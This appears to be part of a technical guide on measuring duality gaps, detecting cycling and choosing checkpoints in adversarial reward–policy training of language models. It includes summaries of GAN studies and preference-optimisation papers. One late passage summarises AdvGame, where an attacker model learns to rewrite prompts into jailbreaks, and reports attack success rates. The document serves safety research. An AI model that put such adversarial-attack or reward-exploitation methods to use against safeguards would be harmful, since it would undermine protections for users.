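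Using a separate scoring set prevents a false alarm. A large reward model can memorize the policy's sampled responses and lower the rewards of only those, which looks like a gain but disappears on new samples. Choosing the best of several searches also tends to pick one that was lucky on the finding set. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) uses three separate sets for the same reason: one to train the players, one to find their strongest opponents and one to compute the gap. If the per-prompt gain has a standard deviation of 1, a scoring set of 1,000 prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06.

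#### Training the fresh adversaries

The starting points should differ as much as possible. Good candidates are the current adversarial reward, the proxy, the retrained proxies that set the likelihood threshold, and, if the game's reward class allows it, a reward model built on another base model. The search also needs its own learning rate, because with one as low as PET's it would hardly move in a few hundred steps, even if there were something to find.

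For the last layer alone, AdvPO's formula gives the worst change to the weights with very little computation, once the curvature of the log-likelihood replaces $M$. The developer then has to score the comparisons to check whether the change stays within the limit. In the example, the quadratic approximation predicts that C can fall by 2.31, but the exact likelihood allows only 2.10.

A reward function that exceeds the limit on the drop in log-likelihood can still be used if its scores are averaged with the proxy's. The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards, so if a fresh adversary has a drop of $d$, an average with weight $t$ on the adversary has a drop of at most $td$, and closer to $t^2 d$ near the proxy. An adversary with a drop of 8 and a limit of 2 can therefore keep at least a quarter of its effect, and often about half. The developer should say whether the reward class includes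 such averages.

In the penalized game, the worst-case value can fall without bound while the policy is far from the solution, so the gap can be infinite. For a run trained this way, the gap is easier to interpret when measured under an explicit likelihood limit.

### The policy's best value under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the policy's half of the gap needs no new training, because the best value has a formula. As in the derivation of RPO, the policy's penalized value for one prompt is $\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the best response and $Z$ is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. That constant is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over all responses, which is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. The policy's best value is therefore

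$$\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

We still have to subtract the baseline's average reward, but it cancels when we compare two policies. The policy's gain from switching to its best response $\pi_r$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, a standard fact that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also uses. At $\beta = 0.05$, a gain of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of 2, which is substantial, so a small gap doesn't mean that the policy is close to its best response.

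#### Estimating the average

The expectation is over the reference model's responses, so a developer can sample $K$ of them per prompt and compute

$$\beta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{r(y_i)/\beta}\Big).$$

This estimate is too low on average. The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so an average that is too low lowers the result more than an equally large upward error raises it. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) bound the bias in the estimate of $\ln Z$ by $\sigma^2/(2Ka^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $a$ the smallest value of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. They sample 24 responses per prompt at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely words, because excluding them can add another bias.

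*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen et al., 2025) applies the same formula to mathematics problems, with 8 responses per prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the estimate uses $\beta = 1/2$. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, 8 samples give an estimate about 0.02 too low, which hardly matters.

Preference rewards can require many more samples. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$, one response in a thousand has a reward of 3, and all others have 0. The true best value is $3 - 0.05\ln 1000 \approx 2.65$. With 24 samples, a developer almost never sees the high-reward response, and the average estimate is 0.07. With 1,000 samples the average is about 1.7, and it takes around 10,000 to come close to the true value. The estimate from $K$ samples always lies between the highest sampled reward and that reward minus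 $\beta\ln K$, so at small $\beta$ the formula amounts to a search for the best response.

Brantley and colleagues avoid this noise by estimating with a larger $\beta$ (0.5) than they use in training (0.001). Using the larger $\beta$ to estimate the gap gives a lower bound that may be far below the true gap, because the best value falls as $\beta$ rises.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the jackknife, which can remove some of the bias. It recomputes an estimate with each sample left out in turn and uses the differences to cancel the part of the bias proportional to $1/K$. The correction can't account for good responses that never appeared among the samples. It can also overshoot, so the uncorrected figure is safer for refuting convergence.

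#### Using the policy's own responses

The policy's samples give a second estimate, which becomes more accurate as the policy approaches its best response. For each response, compute

$$u(y) = r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

If the policy can produce every response that the reference model can, then $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e^{u(y)/\beta}]$ also equals $Z$. When the policy is the best response to the reward, $u$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so even two samples give the exact answer. When $u$ varies a little, the policy's gain is about the variance of $u$ divided by $2\beta$. For example, a standard deviation of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.05$ gives a gain of about 0.1.

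This estimate misses good responses that the policy has almost stopped giving. Samples from the reference model may include them, so it makes sense to compute both estimates and choose whichever is higher on the finding set.

#### Without a KL penalty

With no penalty, the best policy against a given adversarial reward puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. At a solution, all the policy's responses to a prompt must therefore have the same adversarial reward, as A and C do at 0.44. A large spread in reward among responses to the same prompt is evidence that the policy could gain. If the rewards are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, picking the best of 16 responses raises the average reward by about 0.9.

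Best-of-$n$ over samples from the policy, the reference model and a policy trained only on the proxy gives a useful first estimate. It can't find responses that all three are very unlikely to produce, so for an important run the developer should also train a fresh policy against the frozen reward. This policy may write nonsense that the adversary never learned to penalize. Its gain is still a real part of the duality gap for the original policy and reward, but the nonsense may have a very low worst-case reward, so a fresh adversary should score the new policy before anyone rejects the old one.

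### How much a search can miss

Once the scoring data are separate, the remaining errors mostly make the gap look too small. If a fresh adversary finds a gain of 1, it has found a plausible reward function under which the policy does worse by 1. Unless that gain is due to sampling noise, training has not converged. If the adversary finds no gain, training may have reached the solution, or the search may have been poor.

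Poker shows roughly how much a search can miss, because exact answers are available for comparison. Timbers and colleagues froze a policy, trained a neural network with tree search to beat it, and compared the result with the exact value. In two small games, the network found between 86% and 97% of the true figure. In a larger poker game, it found 69% against a player who always calls, while a simple poker heuristic found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the network found 99% and the heuristic 65%. Trying a second kind of search is therefore probably more useful than running the same kind again.

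In chess, the search used by Timbers and colleagues beat an agent saved after 50,000 training steps but failed completely against versions saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the search never won a game by luck and so had nothing to learn from. A reward search can fail in a similar way if clipping hides small changes in reward. In Go, the search learned to beat an agent by exploiting how that agent handled scoring at the end of the game, a weakness that had not shown up when the agent won every game against two standard programs.

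Newer game research uses the same method, with the same caveat. *NashPG* (2025) trains a newly initialized opponent against the frozen policy at each checkpoint it evaluates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does the same for a liar's poker program and describes the opponent's winnings as a lower bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three kinds of opponent and reports the strongest result. In every setting, the other two reached at least 94% of that result. This agreement suggests the search worked well, but all three opponents could have missed the same weaknesses in the policy.

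### Lessons from image generators

The closest precedent for measuring the duality gap between two neural networks comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As in reward–policy training, each network's loss depends on the other network, which makes the losses hard to interpret.

Grnarova and colleagues proposed the duality gap as a measure of GAN training. They estimated it by copying each player, training the copy against the frozen opponent for a fixed number of steps, and evaluating the result. On three artificial datasets, stable runs ended with gaps of 0.03 to 0.14 and unstable ones with gaps of 1.2 to 13.

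They also lengthened the search from 500 to 2,000 steps, which raised the estimates for two failed runs from 10.0 to 12.3 and from 10.8 to 13.7. The ranking of the five runs they tested stayed the same, which supports comparing runs at equal search effort. But the estimates were still growing, so a developer who wants to claim that a gap is below some tolerance should plot the estimate against search effort.

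Picking the strongest opponent from saved checkpoints takes less compute than searching for one. Grnarova and colleagues found that this worked better with checkpoints from both before and after the point in training they were evaluating. For a reward–policy run, old adversarial rewards that meet the likelihood limit take almost no compute to try. But the worst plausible reward for the final policy may never have occurred during training.

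*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) then showed a serious flaw. A gradient search that starts from the current player stays there if the gradient is zero, which happens at a solution but also at many points where a larger change would help. In their experiments, the plain estimate settled near zero even for runs that had diverged or whose generator had collapsed to producing only a few kinds of output.

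They fixed this by adding random noise to the copied player's weights before the search. The estimate then stayed near zero for runs that had converged and became clearly positive for runs that had failed. Noise about as large as the standard deviation of the network's weights worked well. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Grnarova and colleagues measured large gaps mainly in runs that were still oscillating, where the gradients were not zero.

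The principle applies to reward models better than the exact recipe does. Adding noise as large as the weights' standard deviation would probably ruin a pretrained language model, and the damaged reward model would violate the likelihood limit before the search began. Adding moderate noise to the last layer, or starting from an independently retrained proxy, serves the same purpose. The current adversary should remain among the candidates so that a failed search gives a gain of zero rather than a negative one.

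The two GAN studies are good evidence of how the estimate can fail. They are very little help in predicting how large the gap will be for a language model, because both used networks that are small by today's standards and neither involved preference data.

### When no pair has a gap of zero

The duality gap can be zero only if the maximum over policies of the worst-case value equals the minimum over rewards of the best value any policy achieves. Liu and colleagues prove that the two are equal under conditions that neural networks are not guaranteed to meet. If they differ, the gap for every pair of policy and reward is at least the difference between them.

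The duality gap can stay above zero, however long the players train, when a policy can't mix responses. Suppose ten responses each beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, and the allowed drop is 2. In the quadratic approximation, a policy that spreads its answers evenly over all ten has a worst case of about 0.71, because the adversary must divide its allowance among them. A policy restricted to one answer has a worst case of 0.41, so the gap for restricted policies can't fall below about 0.30. A language model that has collapsed to one answer per prompt is in a similar position, although the collapse may be a failure of training rather than a limit on what the model can represent.

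*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) analyses another case, where a policy must satisfy a constraint in an environment whose behaviour is uncertain. The two values also differ in this case, but the difference disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, trained a GAN until it produced good images, then continued training only the generator. The generator's loss fell, but its images got worse. The ordinary duality gap was therefore positive even when the generator made good images, because the frozen discriminator was easy to exploit. The same thing happens when a developer freezes an adversarial reward and overoptimizes a new policy against it.

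Their alternative, the proximal duality gap, lets the discriminator make a limited reply before counting the generator's gain. If the reply is unlimited, only the generator's shortfall remains. In a reward–policy run, this corresponds to the policy's shortfall from $v^*$, which one can test for by training a fresh adversary against the new policy. A pessimistic policy is supposed to do well after the adversary has replied, so this shortfall is the more relevant quantity whenever the ordinary gap does not shrink.

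### Cost, and what counts as small

Training a fresh adversary from each starting point takes about as much compute as training a reward model. Estimating the policy's half of the gap takes less compute with a KL penalty, because the reference model never changes. A developer can sample the reference model's responses once, say 64 for each of 1,000 prompts, and rescore the same 64,000 responses with the adversarial reward from every checkpoint. Training a new policy by reinforcement learning instead may take as much compute as the original run. For comparison, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day to search for a best response in chess or Go. A developer can reasonably run the estimates that need little compute throughout training, and the full procedure on the final checkpoint and one or two before it.

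A limited literature search found no published estimate of this gap for a reward–policy run on a language model. Some papers on language models use related terms for a different problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), for example, proves strong duality for a policy under a safety constraint, but its reward and cost models are fixed, so no adversary chooses among plausible rewards. The work on mathematical reasoning shows that the formula for the policy's best value is practical on language models, but the adversary's half of the estimate, on which the guarantee depends, seems to be untested at that scale.

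There is therefore no established threshold for a small gap, and developers have to choose their own comparison. They can use the Bradley–Terry scale, on which a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a win rate of only 52.5%. A better comparison is how much pessimism was meant to improve the worst case. In the example, the worst case improves by 1.44, from −1.0 for the policy trained on the proxy to 0.44 at the solution, so a gap of 0.05 would be minor but a gap of 1 would not.

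The policy trained only on the proxy can also be used to test the search. Some of its responses should have rewards that the data hardly constrain, so a competent adversary should find a large gain against it. If the search finds only a small gain, either the likelihood limit is too tight for any adversary to matter or the search is too weak, and a small gap for the final policy is uninformative. If the search finds a large gain against the proxy-trained policy but almost none against the final policy, from any starting point and even with several times the effort, that is good evidence that the estimate of the final policy's worst case is accurate.

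The estimated duality gap applies only to the game that the developer wrote down. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), which studies games whose payoffs must be estimated from data, separates errors in the estimated payoffs from what the players could still gain by changing strategies in the estimated game. The duality gap measures only these gains. If every reward function in the class overvalues long answers, the gap can be zero even when the policy gives needlessly long answers.

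## Detecting cycling and choosing which policy to keep

A duality gap is measured for one policy and one adversarial reward. If the gap is still large at the end of a run, longer training might close it. But the policy and reward may instead be cycling around the solution, in which case longer training only changes where in the cycle they stop. A developer needs to know which is happening before choosing a policy to keep.

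### Why two players go round the solution

The simplest game that cycles has two players who each choose a number. One chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ large, and the other chooses $y$ to make it small. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone.

Suppose both players follow their gradients at the same time, with steps of size $s$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - s\,x_t.$$

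Squaring and adding these gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+s^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2),$$

so every step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. With $s = 0.1$, the players go round once in about 63 steps and end each turn 37% farther out. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started.

If the players take turns, the second player responds to the new value of $x$. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 + s\,xy$ then stays constant, so the players stay on an ellipse and neither escape nor converge. With $s = 0.1$, their distance from the solution varies by only about 2.5% either way.

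The running average behaves better. Summing the steps for $x$ shows that the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_T - x_0)/(sT)$. With alternating steps, $x_T$ stays bounded, so the average approaches zero as training continues. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, $x_T$ grows exponentially and the average eventually moves away too. At $s = 0.1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the average is about 1.45 times as far from the solution as the starting point. Simultaneous steps therefore need to be smaller in longer runs, and with $s = 1/\sqrt{T}$ the average approaches the solution at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

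### Cycling between A and C

The reward–policy game resembles $xy$ because the policy's value is linear in the policy's probabilities and linear in the rewards. The table below shows a run of the A, B and C example in which both players always play full best responses. The last column assumes true rewards of 0.8 for A and −0.2 for C, which the data allow.

| Round | Marked-down response | Policy's answer | Value before the adversary replies | Value after it replies | True value |
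|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 2 | A | C | 1.10 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | C | A | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 4 | A | C | 1.10 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

In this run, the average policy answers A half the time and C half the time, and its worst case is about −0.10, slightly worse than the baseline. The theorems showing that averages converge assume either small steps or players who respond to the average of their opponent's past moves instead of the latest one.

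The preference loss can damp the cycle. Adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2$ to the objective that the second player minimizes in the $xy$ game penalizes large values of $y$. For $\mu$ below 2, simultaneous steps then spiral inwards if $s < \mu$ and outwards if $s > \mu$. In the penalized form of the example, $\mu$ corresponds to $\lambda$ times the curvature of the log-likelihood. At the solution, this product is about 2.5 for A's reward and 0.10 for C's, because A has 25 times as many comparisons. It is zero for a response that nobody compared. Cycling is therefore most likely among poorly covered responses, where pessimism matters most.

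A developer can also train the adversary to its best response before every policy step. Policy training then maximizes the policy's worst-case value, which is a concave function of its probabilities, and only steps that are too large cause problems. With SPAC's update, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, the policy in the quadratic approximation of the example settles near the solution if $\tau$ is above about 0.32 and keeps overshooting it if $\tau$ is smaller.

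### Signs of cycling

The most visible sign of cycling is a gold reward that rises and falls several times. One rise followed by one fall is the usual pattern of overoptimization, which can happen without cycling. A flat gold reward doesn't rule out cycling, because if A and C were equally good, the policy could switch between them forever without changing its true quality.

A second sign of cycling is that the preference loss follows the policy's value under the current adversarial reward after a regular delay. The value rises when the policy shifts to a response that the adversary has not penalized. The loss rises later, when the adversary lowers that response's reward and fits the preference data less closely as a result. Close to the solution, this delay is hard to see because the competing responses have nearly equal rewards, so shifting between them barely changes the policy's value.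 Plotting how often the policy gives a certain kind of response against the average reward for that kind works better there. If training is cycling, the frequency peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the reward.

The most informative check is a table that scores every saved policy under every saved reward. Each entry should be the policy's average reward minus the baseline's, since raw scores from different reward functions aren't comparable. For the run above, with each reward taken after the adversary's reply, the table is:

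| Policy | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always A) | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 2 (always C) | 1.10 | −1.0 | 1.10 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 (always A) | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 4 (always C) | 1.10 | −1.0 | 1.10 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Each new policy beats the one before it under the reward it was trained on: policy 2 beats policy 1 under reward 1, and policy 3 beats policy 2 under reward 2. However, policy 1 beats policy 4 by 1.85 under reward 4, so looking only at the earlier comparisons would give a false impression of steady progress. In a converging run, later policies should perform well under both old and new rewards, and the values in the last column should rise.

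The table takes much less compute than a search for best responses. With 20 checkpoints, 500 prompts and 4 responses per prompt, the developer generates 40,000 responses and scores each 20 times. Only rewards that pass the likelihood check belong in the table.

### Telling a cycle from noise and drift

Noise and slow drift can also make old policies beat new ones. To separate them, let $M_{ij}$ be the value of policy $i$ under reward $j$, and compute the average squared difference between policies saved $k$ checkpoints apart:

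$$d(k) = \operatorname{average}_{i,j}\,\big(M_{i+k,\,j} - M_{ij}\big)^2.$$

If the differences are only noise, $d(k)$ is about the same at every $k$, including $k = 1$. If the policy is drifting, $d(k)$ keeps growing. If the policy is cycling, $d(k)$ grows for half a cycle and then shrinks as the policy returns to where it was. Scoring the same policy twice with fresh responses shows how much of $d(k)$ comes from sampling.

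The developer needs checkpoints from at least two full turns of the cycle, preferably eight or more per turn. Sparse checkpoints can hide cycling. If a turn takes 100 steps, a cycling run looks stationary when the developer saves the policy every 100 steps, and seems to drift slowly when the developer saves it every 110 steps.

Some periodic changes have nothing to do with the game. The learning rate may follow a repeating schedule, or the program may go through the prompts in the same order several times. Two short experiments help here:

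- Restart from a checkpoint with the adversary frozen. A cycle between the players stops, and the policy settles on a response to the frozen reward. Swings caused by the data or the schedule continue.
- Restart with both learning rates halved. In the $xy$ game with small steps of sizes $a$ and $b$, one turn takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{ab}$ steps, so halving both doubles it. Random noise has no such period.

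### What the averaging theorems average

Several convergence theorems concern an average over a whole run. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, contains one. It studies a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a preference model judges which answer is better. In each round, the method multiplies the probability of every response by an exponential function of its win rate against the current policy. This is a mirror descent update, and SPAC's policy update has the same form.

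Their theorem bounds the duality gap of the uniform mixture of the policies from all $T$ rounds by $4\sqrt{D/T}$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the starting policy. For a language model, $D$ is very large. A single 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 makes it at least 100. The gap in this game can't exceed 1, so at $D = 100$ the bound is uninformative for runs of up to 1,600 rounds.

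To use the mixture, a developer picks one checkpoint at random to write each whole response. The mixture's value under any reward is exactly the average of the checkpoints' values. Picking a new checkpoint for every token produces a different distribution. Picking one checkpoint at random and deploying it permanently also loses part of the benefit, because the worst reward may depend on the checkpoint picked. In the example, the 94/6 mixture of always-A and always-C policies has a worst case of 0.44. If the developer instead picks one of the two policies with the same odds and keeps it, the average worst case is only $0.94 \times 0.42 - 0.06 \times 1.0 \approx 0.33$.

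Averaging the networks' weights differs from mixing their policies. Suppose one checkpoint gives A, B and C the logits 10, 6 and 0, and another gives them 0, 6 and 10. Each answers B about 2% of the time, and so does their mixture. Even if the logits depend linearly on the weights, averaging the weights gives logits of 5, 6 and 5, and the resulting model answers B 58% of the time.

An exponential moving average of the weights has the same problem and also discards most of the run. With a decay of 0.95 per step, it covers roughly the last 20 steps. In the $xy$ game, this average still circles the solution at 46% of the players' distance from it when a cycle takes 63 steps, and at 98% when a cycle takes 630.

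The developer can distill the mixture into a single model by sampling responses from it and training a new model on them with supervised learning. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the value of the distilled model under any reward differs from the mixture's by at most $2R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of the new model from the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to $0.2R$, so the developer should test the distilled model with fresh adversaries. The distilled model must also sample at temperature 1, because always choosing the most likely token would undo the mixing.

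| What the developer keeps | Cost | Does an averaging theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Random checkpoint for each response | Storage and serving of many models | Yes, if training met the theorem's conditions |
| Model distilled from the mixture | Sampling plus one supervised training run | Only up to the distillation error |
| Averaged weights | Almost nothing | No |
| Moving average of weights | One extra copy during training | No |
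| Last iterate | Nothing | No; it needs a last-iterate theorem |

An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so 100 checkpoints take 1.6 terabytes. Storing them is usually affordable, but keeping many models ready to answer users costs much more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues point out that a mixture is practical when there are only a few rounds, although their implementation returns the last policy.

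### Updates that make the last iterate converge

The alternative is to change the updates so that the last policy itself approaches the solution. An optimistic update uses the previous gradient to anticipate the opponent's next move. If $z$ contains both players' parameters and $F(z)$ is the direction each player wants to move away from, the update is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - s\,\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

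An extragradient update takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original point. Both methods turn the outward spiral of the $xy$ game into an inward one. The table shows the distance from the solution after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, starting from a distance of 1.

| Update | Final distance | Gradient computations per step |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 | 1 |
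| Alternating | about 1 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.006 | 1 |
| Extragradient | 0.007 | 2 |

The optimistic update requires storing one extra gradient and makes individual steps noisier. If the noise in successive batches is independent, the standard deviation of $2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})$ is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times that of a single gradient, though much of the extra noise cancels over the following steps.

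Unequal learning rates help when the preference loss gives the adversary's problem some curvature. With curvature $\mu$ and very small steps, the spiral disappears once the adversary learns more than $4/\mu^2$ times as fast as the policy. This threshold is 4 for $\mu = 1$ and 400 for $\mu = 0.1$. In the pure $xy$ game, which has no curvature, unequal rates only turn the circle into an ellipse, whatever their ratio.

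A KL penalty adds curvature on the policy's side, but it also changes the solution. In the $xy$ game, suppose each player's loss includes a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the player's squared distance from a reference point. If $\mu = 0.2$ and the reference is 1 away from the true solution, small steps converge to a point 0.20 away from the true solution. A larger $\mu$ speeds up convergence but increases this distance. The developer can get closer by moving the reference to the point training just reached and training again. Doing this once cuts the distance to 0.04, and doing it twice cuts it to 0.008.

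*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for a version of this procedure in the game between two policies. For a fixed reference, the divergence between the current policy and the penalized game's solution shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ per step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ the weight of the pull. The proof requires $\eta \le \alpha/L^2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradients can change. It also requires the game to be monotone, which roughly means that, on balance, the players' gradients never push them away from the solution. When training repeatedly moves the reference, the policies converge to the original game's solution, but the theorem gives no rate for this outer loop.

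Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove two results for optimistic updates. The first is a better bound for the mixture. They state it as $4\sqrt{D}/T$, but for $D$ above 1 their proof supports only $4D/T$, which at $D = 100$ is informative after 400 rounds. The second is that the last iterate's divergence from the solution shrinks exponentially if the solution is unique and the step size is at most 1/8, though the theorem doesn't specify the rate.

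Neither result transfers directly to a reward–policy game. Its solution is often not unique, because a response that appears in neither the comparisons nor the answers of the policy or baseline can have any reward low enough that the policy would not gain by choosing it. The proof for optimistic updates also relies on the opponent reacting only slightly to small policy changes. If a policy moves one percentage point of its answers from A to C, no response's win rate against it changes by more than 0.01. In the penalized reward–policy game near the solution, the same move makes the adversary's best response lower C's reward by about 0.10. For a response that nobody compared, the reward can change by as much as the bound on rewards allows.

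### Results in language models

#### Games between two policies

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for safety over three rounds of self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, with lower scores meaning safer responses. On one set of prompts, the average score fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after the three rounds. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts lowered the score only to −4.18.

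This is good evidence that updating the opponent helps. It is much weaker evidence of last-iterate convergence, since three steadily improving policies could equally be the start of a cycle. The implementation also differs from the theory. In each round, it uses the same frozen earlier policy as both the opponent and the reference. Running a round to its optimum would give exactly one step of ordinary mirror descent with step size $1/\alpha$, a method whose last iterate can circle the solution. Wang and colleagues plot the duality gap for Kuhn poker, a very small card game, but not for their language models.

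They also tried putting the KL penalty into the reward, which is equivalent under their theory. After three rounds, this version reached −4.81 instead of −11.38, although its penalty weight was ten times smaller. The convergence theorem is a poor guide to how much a particular implementation improves.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared their optimistic method with INPO, an earlier method based on ordinary mirror descent. The figures are win rates, in percent, against a reference model, as scored by an AI judge.

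| Starting model and benchmark | INPO | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 25.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 37.0 | 36.4 |

The optimistic method probably helped, at least with Mistral, but these results can't show that it did so by preventing cycles. The runs had only three rounds for Mistral and five for Llama, and the paper gives no error bars. Unlike INPO, the optimistic method solves a game without a KL penalty and trains two policies in every round. Either difference could account for part of the improvement.

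#### A reward model against an error generator

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a process reward model in a game against a generator. The reward model judges the individual steps of a solution to a mathematics problem. The generator rewrites correct steps so that they contain subtle errors, and the reward model learns to detect them. The two take turns, with five optimistic gradient updates each. Juneja and colleagues measure the result by using the reward model to guide a separate language model as it solves problems.

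| Training | Average accuracy of the guided solver |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

The entropy bonus rewards both players for keeping their choices varied. Removing it lowers performance by 4.3 percentage points if the optimistic updates are kept, but by only 0.8 if they are removed too, so the two seem to work mainly in combination. This is the most direct evidence for using optimistic updates with a reward model, but Juneja and colleagues don't report variation across training runs or measure whether the players cycled.

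Their convergence theorem assumes strong monotonicity, a stricter condition under which the gradients always pull the players towards the solution. They derive it from the penalties, which make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. But strong concavity doesn't guarantee strong monotonicity in a game like theirs, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss. For example, if one player chooses $x$ to maximize $2xy - x^2/2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize $2xy - y^2/2$, each objective is strongly concave in the player's own variable, yet gradient steps drive both players away from the solution at zero.

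The argument works better for a reward–policy game, because the two players have opposite objectives and these cross-effects cancel. The game still needs a KL penalty on the policy and enough curvature in every direction the adversary can change the rewards. These conditions concern probabilities and rewards, and generally fail for a neural network's weights. Juneja and colleagues state that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

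In their training, half of the reward model's examples are errors from current and past versions of the generator. Using both versions would transfer easily to a reward–policy game, where the adversary could lower the value of a mixture of recent policies. This would make it harder for the policy to gain by returning to an old answer.

#### Moving averages in AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker to rewrite prompts and a defender to answer them safely. One version trains both models on pairwise preferences with the DPO loss. Another trains them on numerical scores with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Paulus and colleagues tested both versions with training text generated by the current models and by copies whose weights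 are moving averages of the current models' weights. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the defender, so lower is better.

| Version | Source of training text | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Moving average | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| DPO | Current models | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| GRPO | Moving average | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| GRPO | Current models | 14.9% | 22.3% |

The moving average helped greatly with DPO but did serious harm with GRPO, so it is not a general cure for instability. Paulus and colleagues suggest that DPO tolerates text from an older model and benefits from the smoothing, while GRPO needs text from the current model.

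The benefit with DPO probably doesn't come from damping a cycle. In the $xy$ game, the outward spiral grows several times faster when each player responds to a lagging average of the other, because each reacts to a position its opponent has already left. The full DPO method also returns the averaged models at the end, so its advantage may come partly from deploying smoother weights and not from the text it trained on.

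The averaging window is also uncertain. Paulus and colleagues give a "decay rate" of 0.95, which normally means the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step. Their printed formula instead gives 95% of the weight to the newest model, which would leave almost no averaging. A developer copying the method should check the code.

These results carry over least to a reward–policy game, because in them the attacker changes prompts, not rewards, and no preference data limit what it can do. A developer who uses a moving average in a reward–policy game should run it both ways and test the averaged model as one more checkpoint.

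### Choosing the policy

The table of saved policies and rewards is also useful for choosing what to deploy. Under each saved reward, the value of a mixture of checkpoints is the weighted average of the entries in that reward's column. Finding the weights with the highest worst-case value is a small linear program that can be solved almost instantly. Usually only a few checkpoints get any weight, so serving the mixture takes far fewer resources than serving a mixture of every checkpoint from the run.

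In the cycling example, this calculation puts 83% of the weight on A and 17% on C, with an apparent worst case of 0.54. That estimate is too optimistic because the table contains only two different rewards. A fresh adversary trained against this mixture finds a plausible reward under which A scores 0.54 and C scores −0.39, which lowers the worst case to 0.38. After adding that reward to the table and solving again, the developer gets 92% A and 8% C, with an apparent worst case of 0.47. This is close to the true solution, which puts 94% on A and has a worst case of 0.44. Game researchers call this approach the double oracle method. In its full form, each round also adds a new best response for the policy.

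For a language model, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Build the table from plausible rewards only, and solve for the best mixture.
2. Shortlist this mixture, the last iterate and the two or three single checkpoints with the highest worst-case values in the table.
3. Train fresh adversaries against each candidate, with the same starting points and the same effort.
4. Add the new rewards to the table and repeat until they no longer change the choice.
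5. Compare the remaining candidates on prompts that played no part in the selection.

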